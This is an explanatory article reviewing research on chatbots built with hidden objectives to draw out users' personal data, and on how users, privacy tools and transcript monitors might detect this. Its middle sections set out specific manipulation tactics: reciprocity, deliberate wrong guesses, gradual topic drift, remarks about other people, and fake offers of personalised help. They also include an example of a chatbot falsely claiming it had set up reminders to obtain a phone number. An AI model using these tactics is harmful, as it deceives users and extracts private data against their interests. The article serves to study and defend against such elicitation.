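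### Where "most effective" and "12.5 times" come from

According to the paper's discussion of its limitations, reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data". Readers could easily take the abstract to mean that these chatbots collected the most data, because it calls strategies based on the social nature of privacy "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". The introduction adds to the confusion by linking the strategies' effectiveness to collecting more data.

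"Most effective" makes sense as a judgement about the whole result. A deployer who wants accurate data and no complaints might prefer the reciprocal strategy, while one who wants as many facts as possible would do better with either of the others. In *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), a news item from the Universitat Politècnica de València, co-author José Such says that some strategies make users realise the chatbot is asking strange questions, but that with social strategies they follow the conversation naturally.

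The paper doesn't combine quantity and accuracy in a single measure, such as the number of true facts per conversation. The count presumably includes invented names, so the direct and user-benefit totals probably overstate how much usable information those chatbots obtained. Nobody has shown whether the reciprocal chatbots obtained more true items than the others.

The distinction disappeared as the result spread. In their slides for the USENIX Security Symposium, Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal chatbot the most effective of the malicious ones, and support this with favourable comments from participants. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), repeats the phrase without mentioning that the other two strategies collected more. Desmarais's Euronews article, *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing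 private information* (2025), then reported that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information", when they had extracted the least of the three malicious types.

The same press release says that malicious chatbots can influence users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. It gives no calculation, and the number appears in neither the paper nor the slides. The paper shows the counts for each strategy as a box plot, a chart of how values are spread, but does not give the averages needed to check the ratio. The researchers also kept the conversations private because they found that even anonymised ones could identify people.

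The words "up to" suggest that 12.5 is the largest of several ratios, perhaps between the most productive malicious chatbot and a benign one, though this is a guess. Such a ratio would be unstable because the benign chatbots collected so little. For example, if a malicious chatbot averaged 10 items, the ratio would be 12.5 if the benign one averaged 0.8, but about 8 if it averaged 1.2. The multiple is therefore not well supported, although the finding that malicious chatbots collected significantly more is.

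### The comparison with a web form

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a web form. The form offered a more personalised chat in return for optional details, including age, city, income and religion, and ended with an open question. Only 12 of 50 people (24%) gave any information. The paper contrasts this with the more than 90% of people who gave information to malicious chatbots.

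The researchers recruited the 50 people in the form group separately from the randomised trial. They compared this group with people who had used two of the nine malicious chatbots, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions of Llama 3 70B, chosen because they had been the most successful at obtaining personal information. In all, 39 of the 40 people who used the user-benefit version and 40 of the 43 who used the reciprocal version disclosed something. The gap between these users and the form group is far too wide to be chance, but differences between the groups, or the choice of the two best chatbots, could account for some of it.

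The situations also differed in ways that favoured the chatbots. People saw the form before they had received any help, and could skip it with one click. In a chat, the request itself discloses something, as when a person asks for honeymoon advice. The paper also reports that people answered 84% and 88% of the two chatbots' personal questions, while only 6% of the form group completed every field. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first two count questions answered and the third counts people who completed the whole form, which excludes someone who filled in 13 of its 14 listed fields.

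The better evidence that the chatbots worked is how much detail participants gave them. When one participant asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met and whether they were planning a wedding soon. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and would marry at the beach in August, and that their mother still opposed the match. The form's open question received three replies, one of which said that the person liked country music. This agrees with Adam and Klumpe's finding that people disclose more when asked in a conversation.

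False data was a problem with the form too. Four of the 12 people who filled it in gave false details, including all three who completed every field.

### How far the results apply

Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes and knew they were taking part in a study, so they may have trusted the chatbots because they trusted the researchers. Zhan and colleagues reply that people still reacted very differently to different chatbots, and that many lied about facts they had already given to Prolific. Trust in the researchers is unlikely to explain those differences, because every group took part under the same conditions, but it could still have raised the amount everyone disclosed.

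The setting may also have favored the direct chatbots. Prolific users routinely answer questions about their age, country and job, so a blunt request for these facts might seem normal in a study but suspicious on a shop's website. If so, the direct strategy would lose some of its advantage outside a study. The trial didn't test this, because it had no group that used the chatbots in an everyday setting.

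Each participant had only one short session, and the 60 conversations that the researchers coded by hand averaged about 27 turns. *Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of conversations that users had shared through public links, found that 60% of private disclosures in longer conversations came in the final quarter, perhaps because people become less careful or because they add details as their request becomes more specific. Short sessions could therefore miss many disclosures. They might also understate the effect of the reciprocal strategy in particular if trust takes several sessions to build, though repeated sympathy could equally start to seem insincere.

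A more basic problem is that the count treats every item equally. Someone who mentions their age, country and a hobby scores three, while someone who gives only a home address scores one. Age, hobbies and country were the most common disclosures, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income came up less often. The strategy that collects the most items may therefore not be the best at obtaining an email address or a diagnosis. The count also leaves out what a reader could infer, which *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes as building up over many turns.

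The models are now old and, apart from Llama 3 70B, small. Before the trial, the researchers tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same instructions and made-up user messages, and its replies were similar to those of the models they chose. This suggests that the results were not limited to freely downloadable models, but no participant talked to GPT-4o. Newer models might follow a reciprocal strategy more skilfully and ask fewer clumsy questions, or they might refuse more often.

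Nobody appears to have repeated the trial on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiment, *Power of Words*, tested GPT-4o and two Qwen models on 84 people. The chatbot used different tactics, which it chose according to the user's state. Participants also rated the data-collecting chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy, so that part of the result has some support from a second team.

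## Wrong guesses, gradual topic changes and inference from harmless answers

A user who recognises a question about their income or health can decline to answer it. A chatbot can avoid asking such a question by making a remark that leads the user to volunteer the detail, or by asking about something harmless and inferring the detail from the answer.

### Four ways to draw out a detail

*Power of Words* tested four tactics for getting people to volunteer personal data. One is to state a false assumption, which invites a correction. For example, a man asks a chatbot for a restaurant for his wedding anniversary, and it says it will look only at expensive places because he clearly isn't worried about the price. He replies that he is, since he lost his job in March. The chatbot has learned about his budget and his employment without asking about either. Correcting a mistake doesn't feel like disclosing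 personal data, and people often explain why the assumption was wrong, which can reveal more than the correction itself. Chatbots also often make wrong assumptions about users unintentionally, so one wrong guess isn't evidence of a hidden objective.

A conversation can also drift towards a private matter. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to suggest a weekend walk near the coast. It suggests one and says it sounds as though she needs a break. She agrees, so it asks whether work has been busy, and then what she does for a living. Each question follows from her last answer, but her occupation is irrelevant to the choice of walk.

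A chatbot can prompt users to compare themselves with others by mentioning what other people do. For example, when a user asks for healthier lunches, the chatbot says that many people are changing their diet because of their blood pressure, and asks if that is true for the user too. The user replies that they have taken tablets for it since last year. The remark makes a medical detail seem ordinary, and the user cannot check whether the chatbot knows anything about other people's diets.

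A chatbot can use the promise of personalised help as a pretext for asking directly for personal data. For example, when a student asks for somewhere quiet to study, the chatbot might offer to tailor its suggestions if he shares his home address, even though the name of his neighbourhood would work just as well. The offer is believable because personal details often do improve an answer.

These tactics overlap. The researchers' version of the pretext also included false claims that a user might want to correct, so its results don't show the effect of promising personalised help alone.

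### Choosing a tactic for each user

A chatbot can use one tactic throughout or choose tactics based on how the user responds. In the adaptive version in *Power of Words*, a language model estimates at each turn how willing the user is to share personal details and how precise their answers are. If the user is willing and precise, the chatbot changes the topic gradually. If they are precise but reluctant, it makes wrong guesses, and if they are willing but vague, it makes remarks about other people. If they are reluctant and vague, it promises personalised help.

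The researchers based this scheme on theories of how to influence behaviour, not on evidence about which tactic works on whom. They did check the estimates of users' willingness on 200 conversations from two public collections. Ratings from three models closely matched a human annotator's, with agreement between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To test whether matching the tactic to the user helps, the researchers also built a version that picked among the four tactics at random.

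### An experiment with 84 people

In November 2024, the researchers recruited 84 Chinese adults through posters in WeChat groups. Their average age was 24, and 50 of them had a technical background. Each person held nine conversations on a site that looked like ChatGPT: three about study, three about work and three about everyday life. They could ask whatever they liked within those subjects, and believed the research was about their experience of using chatbots.

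Some of the chatbots tried to obtain one chosen category of personal data, such as financial or medical data, and others tried to obtain any personal data. The researchers tested seven versions in each setting: one for each of the four tactics, the random version, the adaptive version and a baseline. The baseline also tried to obtain personal data without being noticed, but it used none of the tactics.

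Chatbots that used the tactics obtained the category of data they sought in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. The adaptive version succeeded most often, at 73.3%. The pretext alone reached 63.3%, random choice 56.8%, remarks about other people 53.5%, gradual topic changes 49.5% and wrong guesses 46.2%. Chatbots succeeded more often in conversations about study than about everyday life, perhaps because questions about money or achievements fit more naturally into conversations about study.

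The results also depended heavily on the kind of data. The table gives the share of conversations in which users disclosed each kind.

| Kind of data | When the chatbot targeted it | When the chatbot had no particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
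| Authenticating | 44% | 0% |

Targeting made little difference for lifestyle data, because people talked about their habits whatever data the chatbot targeted. Targeting mattered most for authenticating data, which helps prove who someone is. Chatbots obtained some in 43.7% of the conversations that targeted it, in about 4% of those that targeted tracking or medical data, and in none of those without a target. The 43.7% covers the whole category, so it doesn't show how often people disclosed something as sensitive as a password.

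The researchers describe two conversations in detail, with the wording changed to protect the participants. In one, a student struggling to revise for final exams asked for help with time management. The chatbot recommended a well-known technique for working in short blocks and asked what the main distractions were. The student named an online game. The chatbot then offered to set up personalised reminders and said it would need a phone number. The student gave one, and the chatbot said the reminders were ready, although no reminder service existed. The mortgage tutor, by contrast, did send the guide it had promised.

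The paper introduces the other conversation as a failed attempt to get a personal ID number, but the printed exchange is about a work login. A user wanted help organising project files and named the internal system their team used. The chatbot remarked that other professionals found this system hard to connect to outside tools, and the user agreed that it was annoying. The chatbot then offered to sync the files if the user provided their login details. Company policy forbade this, so the user refused and didn't have to work out whether the offer was genuine. The chatbot went back to helping with the files.

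### How well the numbers hold up

If the researchers split the 84 people evenly among seven versions in two settings, each group had about six people. With nine conversations per person, that makes 54 conversations per group, and one unusually open person would account for a sixth of them. Openness varied widely, with the least forthcoming participant disclosing at about an eighth of the rate of the most forthcoming.

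Even if all 54 conversations were independent, a lead as wide as the adaptive version's over random choice would occur by chance in about 7% of experiments. Its lead over the pretext alone was smaller. The paper reports a highly significant difference among the seven versions in how many targeted items they obtained, but the test appears to treat conversations with the same person as if they came from different people. The paper therefore gives only weak evidence that judging the user's willingness adds anything to having several tactics available.

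The paper also gives two different success rates for the baseline. It reports that tactics raised success by 205.4%, from 20.2% to 61.7%, and a few lines later that the adaptive version raised it by 124.2%, from 32.7% to 73.3%. It presents both baseline figures as the share of conversations that yielded targeted data and doesn't reconcile them.

The first baseline might be an average over kinds of data and the second an average over conversations, but this is a guess. It is based on the success rates, which average about 62% for the six kinds of data, close to the 61.7% in the headline result, and about 57% for the six versions that used tactics.

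The tactics tripled the success rate compared with the lower baseline, and raised it by about three-quarters, from 33% to 57%, compared with the higher one. The evidence that wrong guesses, the weakest tactic, are effective depends on which baseline is right. Their success rate of 46.2% is clearly better than 20.2%, but a gap as wide as the one between 46.2% and 32.7% would occur by chance in about 15% of experiments of this size. The adaptive version did much better than either baseline. The baseline chatbot was also trying to collect data, so neither baseline shows how much people would have told an ordinary chatbot.

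The results for remarks about other people contain another inconsistency. This version reportedly obtained targeted data in 53.5% of conversations, but only 0.31 targeted items on average. If both figures are per conversation, they cannot both be right, because the average would have to be at least 0.535. The same version obtained the most personal data overall, averaging 3.71 items. This tactic may get people talking without leading them to the targeted information.

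The researchers did not check whether the disclosures were true, which they say was to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. But many people in the 502-person trial gave false details, and an invented phone number would count as a success in this study.

The paper also concludes that the attack works equally well with different models, because the results were similar whether GPT-4o or one of two Qwen models from Alibaba estimated the user's state and planned the approach. However, GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw, so the experiment shows only that a small model can do the planning. It doesn't show whether a small model could hold the conversation, how newer models would behave, or how people who are older or less used to technology would respond.

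### Inferring facts that nobody asks about

A model can infer personal facts from small clues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about a junction on their commute where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 real Reddit users. In 85% of cases, its first guess about facts such as location, income and sex matched the label that the researchers had assigned by reading the user's profile.

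Those comments already existed, but a chatbot can prompt new ones. It might ask how someone gets to work, use the answer to narrow down the city, and then ask about the weather or a local festival to narrow it further. None of the answers would seem sensitive by itself.

Staab and colleagues simulated this because testing it on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns. They had GPT-4 act as a friendly conversation partner with the hidden aim of finding out where users lived, their age and their sex. At each turn, it made private notes on what it had inferred and used them to plan its next reply. GPT-4 also played the users, working from 20 invented profiles and instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time overall: 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

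The figure for sex is less impressive than the one for location, because random guessing would get sex right about half the time and there are far more possible locations. But the researchers had given the simulated users real comments containing subtle clues, which may have made them drop more hints than a cautious person would. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that chatted without steering the conversation, so it cannot show how much the steering helped.

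More recent studies use real chatbot conversations, but they test only inference, not steering. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves directly, then had the model Llama 3.3 70B guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system finds most true cases and raises few false alarms.

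| Fact inferred | Llama 3.3 70B | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model could reliably identify a person's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. Country may sometimes have been easy to infer, though. The filter removed direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but that list doesn't include location, so place names may have remained. Most of the Brazilians also presumably wrote in Portuguese, which would have pointed to their country.

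The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and classified about half of the women as men. It placed many fluent English speakers from Nigeria and Pakistan in the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Someone who doesn't fit the model's assumptions may keep their real details private, but a company could still act on the wrong guesses.

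Accuracy also depends on the kind of information the model infers. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, the model's first answer was right for 76.5% of the 2,166 facts it tried to infer. It did slightly better on demographic and economic facts than on mental health, which people often describe indirectly. Personality is much harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) had models judge speakers' personalities from 555 interviews, then compared those judgements with the speakers' own answers to a personality questionnaire. The strongest correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

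People find it difficult to predict what a model can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people in the United States short texts that each gave away one personal attribute. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did well with location but missed most of the clues to occupation. A model inferred that one writer was a taxi driver from a text saying that turning 30 had been fine and that people respected the writer more for driving them around.

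Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute a text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most people changed the wording but kept the clue. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. People may be more alert to clues about themselves than to clues in the synthetic online comments used in the study, but in an ordinary chat nobody tells them which fact to protect.

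An assistant can also reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants private information about a user and asked them to reply to messages from hotels, colleagues and others. For example, a reply might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and the recipient could guess that the user has diabetes. Three recent models instructed to protect privacy named the sensitive attribute in under 1% of cases. Another model that read only their replies still had it among its top three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting guesses that would have been right anyway. The study measures leakage rather than elicitation, because the assistants were trying to help the user and nobody was trying to extract information.

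### When no one intends to collect anything

An ordinary assistant can also draw out personal details through its assumptions, without being told to. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied assistants that keep notes on past conversations. A user might mention that their shifts are changing. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that assumes they work shifts, and the user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the notes. If the assistant assumes wrongly, the user can correct it only by disclosing the truth.

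The researchers simulated 300 users based on records from a US census survey, with 80 conversations each, and tested four models as the assistant. All the assistants kept notes, but only some could consult them during a conversation. By the later conversations, another reading of the notes revealed more about users whose assistants had consulted their notes, although for one model the reverse was true for about the first half of the run.

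The difference came from what the assistants said. Users disclosed personal attributes in their opening messages about equally often whether or not the assistant could consult its notes. After the assistant had replied, they disclosed an attribute in 18.5% of messages if it could consult its notes and 12.1% if it couldn't. Starting halfway through some simulations, the researchers also removed all mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. New disclosures of those attributes fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000.

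Most assumptions that assistants carried over from earlier conversations were correct, so users mainly confirmed them. A right guess can therefore be as useful to a collector as a wrong one. Users often let wrong assumptions pass, which might help explain why wrong guesses were the least successful tactic in *Power of Words*. But these users were simulated, and real people might object more readily or ignore the assumption altogether. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people. For all eight, the assistant's notes revealed more new attributes during periods when the assistant could consult those notes, even though the researchers had asked participants not to state any attributes.

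The assistants' instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged seeking personal data. Telling the assistants not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them reduced disclosure to about the level seen when they had no access to notes, and kept most of the improvement in the answers. Deployers can therefore easily reduce this effect by giving the same instruction.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 entries saved by ChatGPT's memory feature. The entries came from the accounts of 65 of the 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT data under European data-protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". Since most of the donors lived in Europe, the researchers may have missed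 some requests in other languages, but probably too few to change the overall result.

GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. It labelled 52% as recording something psychological, usually a wish or a goal, and some entries fell into both groups. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The labels for personal data are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks it to, so even a rough 7% suggests that the feature does not always follow the policy.

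Most memory entries stayed close to what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. Separately, GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as stated or closely paraphrased by the user, and another 14% as following logically from what the user had said. The rest had little or no support in the text, though some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

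Saving a fact without asking permission is different from steering someone into revealing it. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stored, but not whether it had chosen its questions to obtain that information. An entry about a user's health would look the same whether the user mentioned the condition while asking for a recipe or the chatbot spent ten turns leading up to it, so only the conversation could help tell the two apart.

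## What users notice and whether warnings help

Users read each message as it arrives, so they have the first chance to spot an attempt to obtain their data. To stop it, they normally have to notice something odd, judge that it is manipulation, and act on that judgment before sending the data. Any of these steps can fail. The woman learning about mortgages may give the company her email address because she doesn't notice that the tutor offers its guide only by email, or because she notices but assumes the guide is too long for the chat. She may also suspect that the company wants her address for a mailing list, but give it anyway because she wants the guide.

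Some people protect themselves without judging whether the chatbot is manipulating them. They need only feel that a question is none of the chatbot's business to give a vague or false answer, as many participants did in the 502-person trial.

### Recognising manipulation in eleven scenarios

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people respond to dark patterns in chatbot replies. A dark pattern is a design or way of speaking that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, over Zoom. Each participant read eleven short scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether they saw manipulation, what they would do about it and who was responsible.

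Participants recognised some kinds of manipulation much more often than others. When a chatbot added Amazon products to its advice on sleeping better, 31 participants recognised the manipulation, and 29 did when a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to needless padding in an answer about a programming error, and 17 to excessive flattery.

Two scenarios concerned privacy. In one, the user is giving short, flat answers to an AI character when it suddenly asks if it can raise something personal. It later says it likes getting to know people deeply. The neutral character asks if the user wants to talk about anything, and drops the matter when the user says no. In the other scenario, the user has told ChatGPT about their childhood, a breakup and their mental health over several sessions. When they say they feel stuck, it draws conclusions about them from those details.

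By one count, 29 of the 34 participants recognised the second scenario, which the researchers call behavioural profiling via dialogue. One complained of the assistant "knowing too much detail" about them. The researchers list the unprompted intimate questions among neither the best nor the least recognised patterns, but many participants found them unsettling, and one felt the chatbot was snooping. Experience seemed to help. Another participant became more sensitive to such intrusions after a chatbot unexpectedly asked about their boss during a conversation about careers.

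The figure of 29 may be too high. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 dark patterns on average, or 68%, but their analysis of how people responded covers 310 recognised cases out of a possible 374, or 83%. The 29 comes from this second analysis, which also has a higher count for flattery, at 25 participants rather than 17. Some participants saw the manipulation only on reflection or after an explanation, and the higher counts may include them, but this is a guess.

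Even the lower figures probably overstate what people would notice in a real conversation. Participants had a neutral reply for comparison, and the researchers asked them to judge whether the replies were manipulative. They were also reading prewritten exchanges rather than trying to finish a task of their own. The intimate questions came abruptly, which probably made them easier to notice than a gradual change of topic, and a chatbot that infers a fact from harmless answers may give users nothing to notice. The figures also count only correct detections, so they don't show how often the same people would wrongly suspect a chatbot of manipulation.

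### Why politeness and flattery pass as normal

People who noticed an intrusion did not always call it manipulation. One participant said that the intimate question "crossed a line and made me uncomfortable", but did not consider it manipulative. Shi and colleagues quote the same participant elsewhere as saying that users can do little about such questions, but that a personal question could be fun in a chat meant for entertainment.

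Participants excused politeness and flattery even more readily, because people expect a chatbot to be nice. In the flattery scenario, a user asks for an honest estimate of their IQ, and the chatbot places them in the top 1–2%. One participant, who rated their own understanding of AI as very low, said they would assume the chatbot was right. Others took the compliments as sincere, and one described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". In another scenario, a chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply.

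Friendly behaviour is easy to see as innocent because harmless assistants are also agreeable and thorough. It also rarely gets in the user's way. Participants became suspicious when a reply wasted their time or promoted something, but those concentrating on the task often saw nothing wrong as long as they got their answer. A chatbot that collects data through sympathy or good answers would benefit from users judging replies this way, which fits the finding that people trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones.

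An earlier experiment on web pages by Luguri and Strahilevitz, which Shi and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Subtle dark patterns more than doubled the rate at which people signed up for a suspicious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

People who did recognise a dark pattern usually rejected it, but in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) they still preferred the manipulative reply. The share was 8 of 29 (28%) for behavioural profiling and 1 of 31 (3%) for product recommendations. An assistant that remembers a user's problems may give better advice, which could explain the difference.

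Others wanted to resist but felt helpless. Some planned to check facts elsewhere or tell the chatbot to stop advertising. The study did not test whether these plans would work, and a user's instruction might not override a deployer's.

### Privacy notices and controls inside the chat

Software can help with the first step by pointing out personal data before the user sends it. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) added a notice that does this to a copy of ChatGPT's interface. Ten computer science students used the copy for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract, working with materials that contained personal details. The first session had no notice. In the second, one to four days later, the notice appeared in a panel when a student tried to send a name, email address, phone number,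 postal address, date of birth or social security number. The student could replace the item with a label or a fake value, make some items vaguer, or send the message unchanged.

Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One left out some details at first but later stopped doing so, and one hardly used the chatbot. With the panel, three students disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged. The tenth again hardly used the chatbot and sent the flagged data. Four students also began removing some details themselves before trying to send a message.

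The researchers had set the panel to ignore health and financial details. Only one student looked for data the panel had missed. Four others noticed items such as a bank account number, or realised there might be other sensitive data, but did nothing. A partial warning may therefore lead people to treat anything it doesn't flag as safe.

The change between sessions is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten people. But every student saw the panel only in the second session, and a privacy panel also gives participants a strong hint about what the researchers want to see. The study cannot show whether people would keep responding after seeing the same warning every day for a month.

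In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran a larger, randomised test of a different control. A chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, including questions about their education and work. Afterwards, 66 people submitted their transcripts unchanged and 62 could edit them freely. The other 60 could also edit freely, with a language model that highlighted identifying details and gave them the option of replacing each one with a placeholder or vaguer wording.

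| | Free editing | Editing with highlighted details |
|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details | 2.6% increase | 41.2% decrease |
| Participants who reduced their identifying details | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Average agreement that editing improved their sense of privacy control (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 |

People who edited freely often fixed typing errors or added to their answers, and some additions revealed more. Yet the two groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected. The highlighted version did not significantly reduce the quality of the answers, which suggests that many of the identifying details were unnecessary. With highlighting, the quarter of participants who had disclosed the most identifying details removed 36% of them, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the fewest.

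Neither experiment tested an assistant that tried to obtain data covertly. The students overshared details the chatbot had not sought, taking them from their task materials. The interview chatbot asked for personal information openly and with consent.

Editing a transcript afterwards would not stop covert elicitation, because a deployer with access to the conversation has each message as soon as the user sends it. The edits in the experiment did not keep anything from the researchers either, because Li and colleagues also asked both editing groups for their original transcripts, promising confidentiality, and everyone agreed.

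A warning before sending is more promising, provided that the deployer doesn't control it. The students' panel, for example, detected personal data within the browser. But such a warning relies on the user to judge whether the task requires the data, and the tactic distorts that judgement. Suppose the panel appeared as the mortgage tutor's user typed her email address. She would already know that her message contained it. She would then consider whether the task required it, as most of the students did, and decide that it did, because the tutor had offered the guide only by email.

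The panel would also miss her plan to buy in the spring, because purchase plans aren't among the six kinds of data it checks for. It checks only the user's messages, whereas an automated monitor could also read the chatbot's.

### Questions a user can ask

Users can ask themselves some questions that a warning about a name or phone number leaves out. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Question | In the mortgage example | Basis |
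|---|---|---|
| Does the task need this detail, or would a vaguer one do? | A rough income may be enough to estimate what she can borrow. | Evidence from studies of oversharing |
| Can I get the help without giving it? | She can ask to read the guide in the chat. | Reasoned advice |
| Did I raise this subject, or did the chatbot? | The tutor brought up email. | Reasoned advice, with some support from Shi and colleagues |
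| Who will receive it, and what else might they do with it? | The company may sell her address to brokers. | Reasoned advice |
| What does it add to what I have already said? | Her address connects her to her plan to buy in the spring. | Reasoned advice, based on evidence about inference |

The best supported question for users to ask is whether the task needs the detail. Eight of the ten students considered it when deciding what to share. One saw that the panel had flagged dates of birth, went back to the task description, and removed them because the task didn't need them. The transcript experiment also found that people could use placeholders and vaguer wording without a significant loss of quality. This agrees with the earlier finding that making a text more general hides a fact better than rewording it. The question also helps when users correct a chatbot. The man whose chatbot assumed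 he could afford an expensive restaurant can give it a price limit without mentioning that he lost his job.

Users who ask for the help without giving the detail don't need to work out the chatbot's motives. If they still get the help, they have kept the detail private with little effort. This won't always work, since a chatbot can't check whether two medicines are safe together without knowing what they are.

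Participants were uncomfortable with sudden intimate questions, which gives some support to the idea that users should check who raised a subject. But an honest adviser also has to raise subjects the user hasn't thought of, so a chatbot doing this is a reason to pause but doesn't prove that it has a hidden objective. Asking the chatbot who will receive the data is even less reliable, because the reciprocal chatbots promised confidentiality while collecting personal data. The deployer's published privacy policy is a better source, though a dishonest deployer can mislead users there too.

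The last question guards against a mistake that two of the students may have made. They thought it was fairly safe to share a single detail, or a document without the name at the top. But a single email address can be enough to identify someone, and a document can identify its owner without naming them.

People may also forget to ask these questions while busy with a task. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) argues that privacy lessons learned elsewhere may not carry over into practice, because people don't learn them at the moment they decide what to share. One fixed habit, such as pausing before typing any contact detail, may be easier to keep than asking five questions, but none of these studies tested either approach against covert elicitation.

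### Whether protection should rest on users

Users have to infer a chatbot's hidden objective from replies that an honest chatbot might also give. Watching for hidden objectives in every conversation takes effort and makes honest help harder to use. Teaching people more about AI may not solve this. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between how well participants said they understood AI and how well they recognised dark patterns, although 34 people are too few to rule one out. One participant pointed out that users can't avoid manipulation they don't notice.

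Most participants did not blame users. In the scenario with the false counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, researchers in another study recommended that companies make data easy to delete and let users "strip the chatbot of social and emotional layers". A deployer that wants to collect data covertly has little reason to adopt such measures, so a platform or regulator would have to require them.

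The case for leaving some of the protection to users is that only they know what they consider private. One of the students was more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, while another didn't mind sharing their own. A filter that blocked all personal details would frustrate the second student and make some tasks impossible.

Chiu and Foote (2026) found similar differences when they interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika. Some felt free to share intimate details, while others set limits. One user described sharing secrets of a "medium range" but not the deepest ones. The researchers draw on a theory that people regard private information as their own and make rules about who may know it.

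But many of these users felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with their data. They could decide what to tell the chatbot, but not who else would see it. Users may be the best judges of what to share, but they can judge well only if they know who wants the information and why. A deployer that covertly elicits personal data withholds this from them.

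## Detecting elicitation from the conversation

A transcript monitor is a program that reads both sides of a conversation and rates how suspicious the assistant's conduct is. It can read thousands of conversations, whereas a user sees only one, usually while busy with something else. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that three parties could run a monitor: a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, a browser extension on the customer's side, and a consumer-protection body that reads transcripts from complaints. The last two would not normally see the deployer's system prompt, so they would have to infer a hidden objective from the conversation alone.

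### What a detector can look for

The simplest sign of elicitation is personal data in the user's messages. In the mortgage example, a program can easily find the email address because of its format. The buyer's plan to buy in the spring has no fixed format, so the program has to detect it from the meaning of the sentence.

A detector can also look for requests in the assistant's messages. This would have worked fairly well in the 502-person trial, where the malicious chatbots asked for personal data far more often than the benign ones. But it could flag an honest pharmacy chatbot that needs to ask every customer's age, and miss the mortgage tutor, which asks for an address only once. It would also miss a wrong guess that invites a correction, because the guess contains no request.

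A request that doesn't fit the task is stronger evidence. For example, a pension calculation needs a date of birth, but a recipe doesn't. To find a mismatch, the detector has to determine what the user wants and whether less specific information would be enough. The emailed guide is a hard case because sending it requires an address. The mismatch comes earlier, when the tutor offers to email something it could have shown in the chat.

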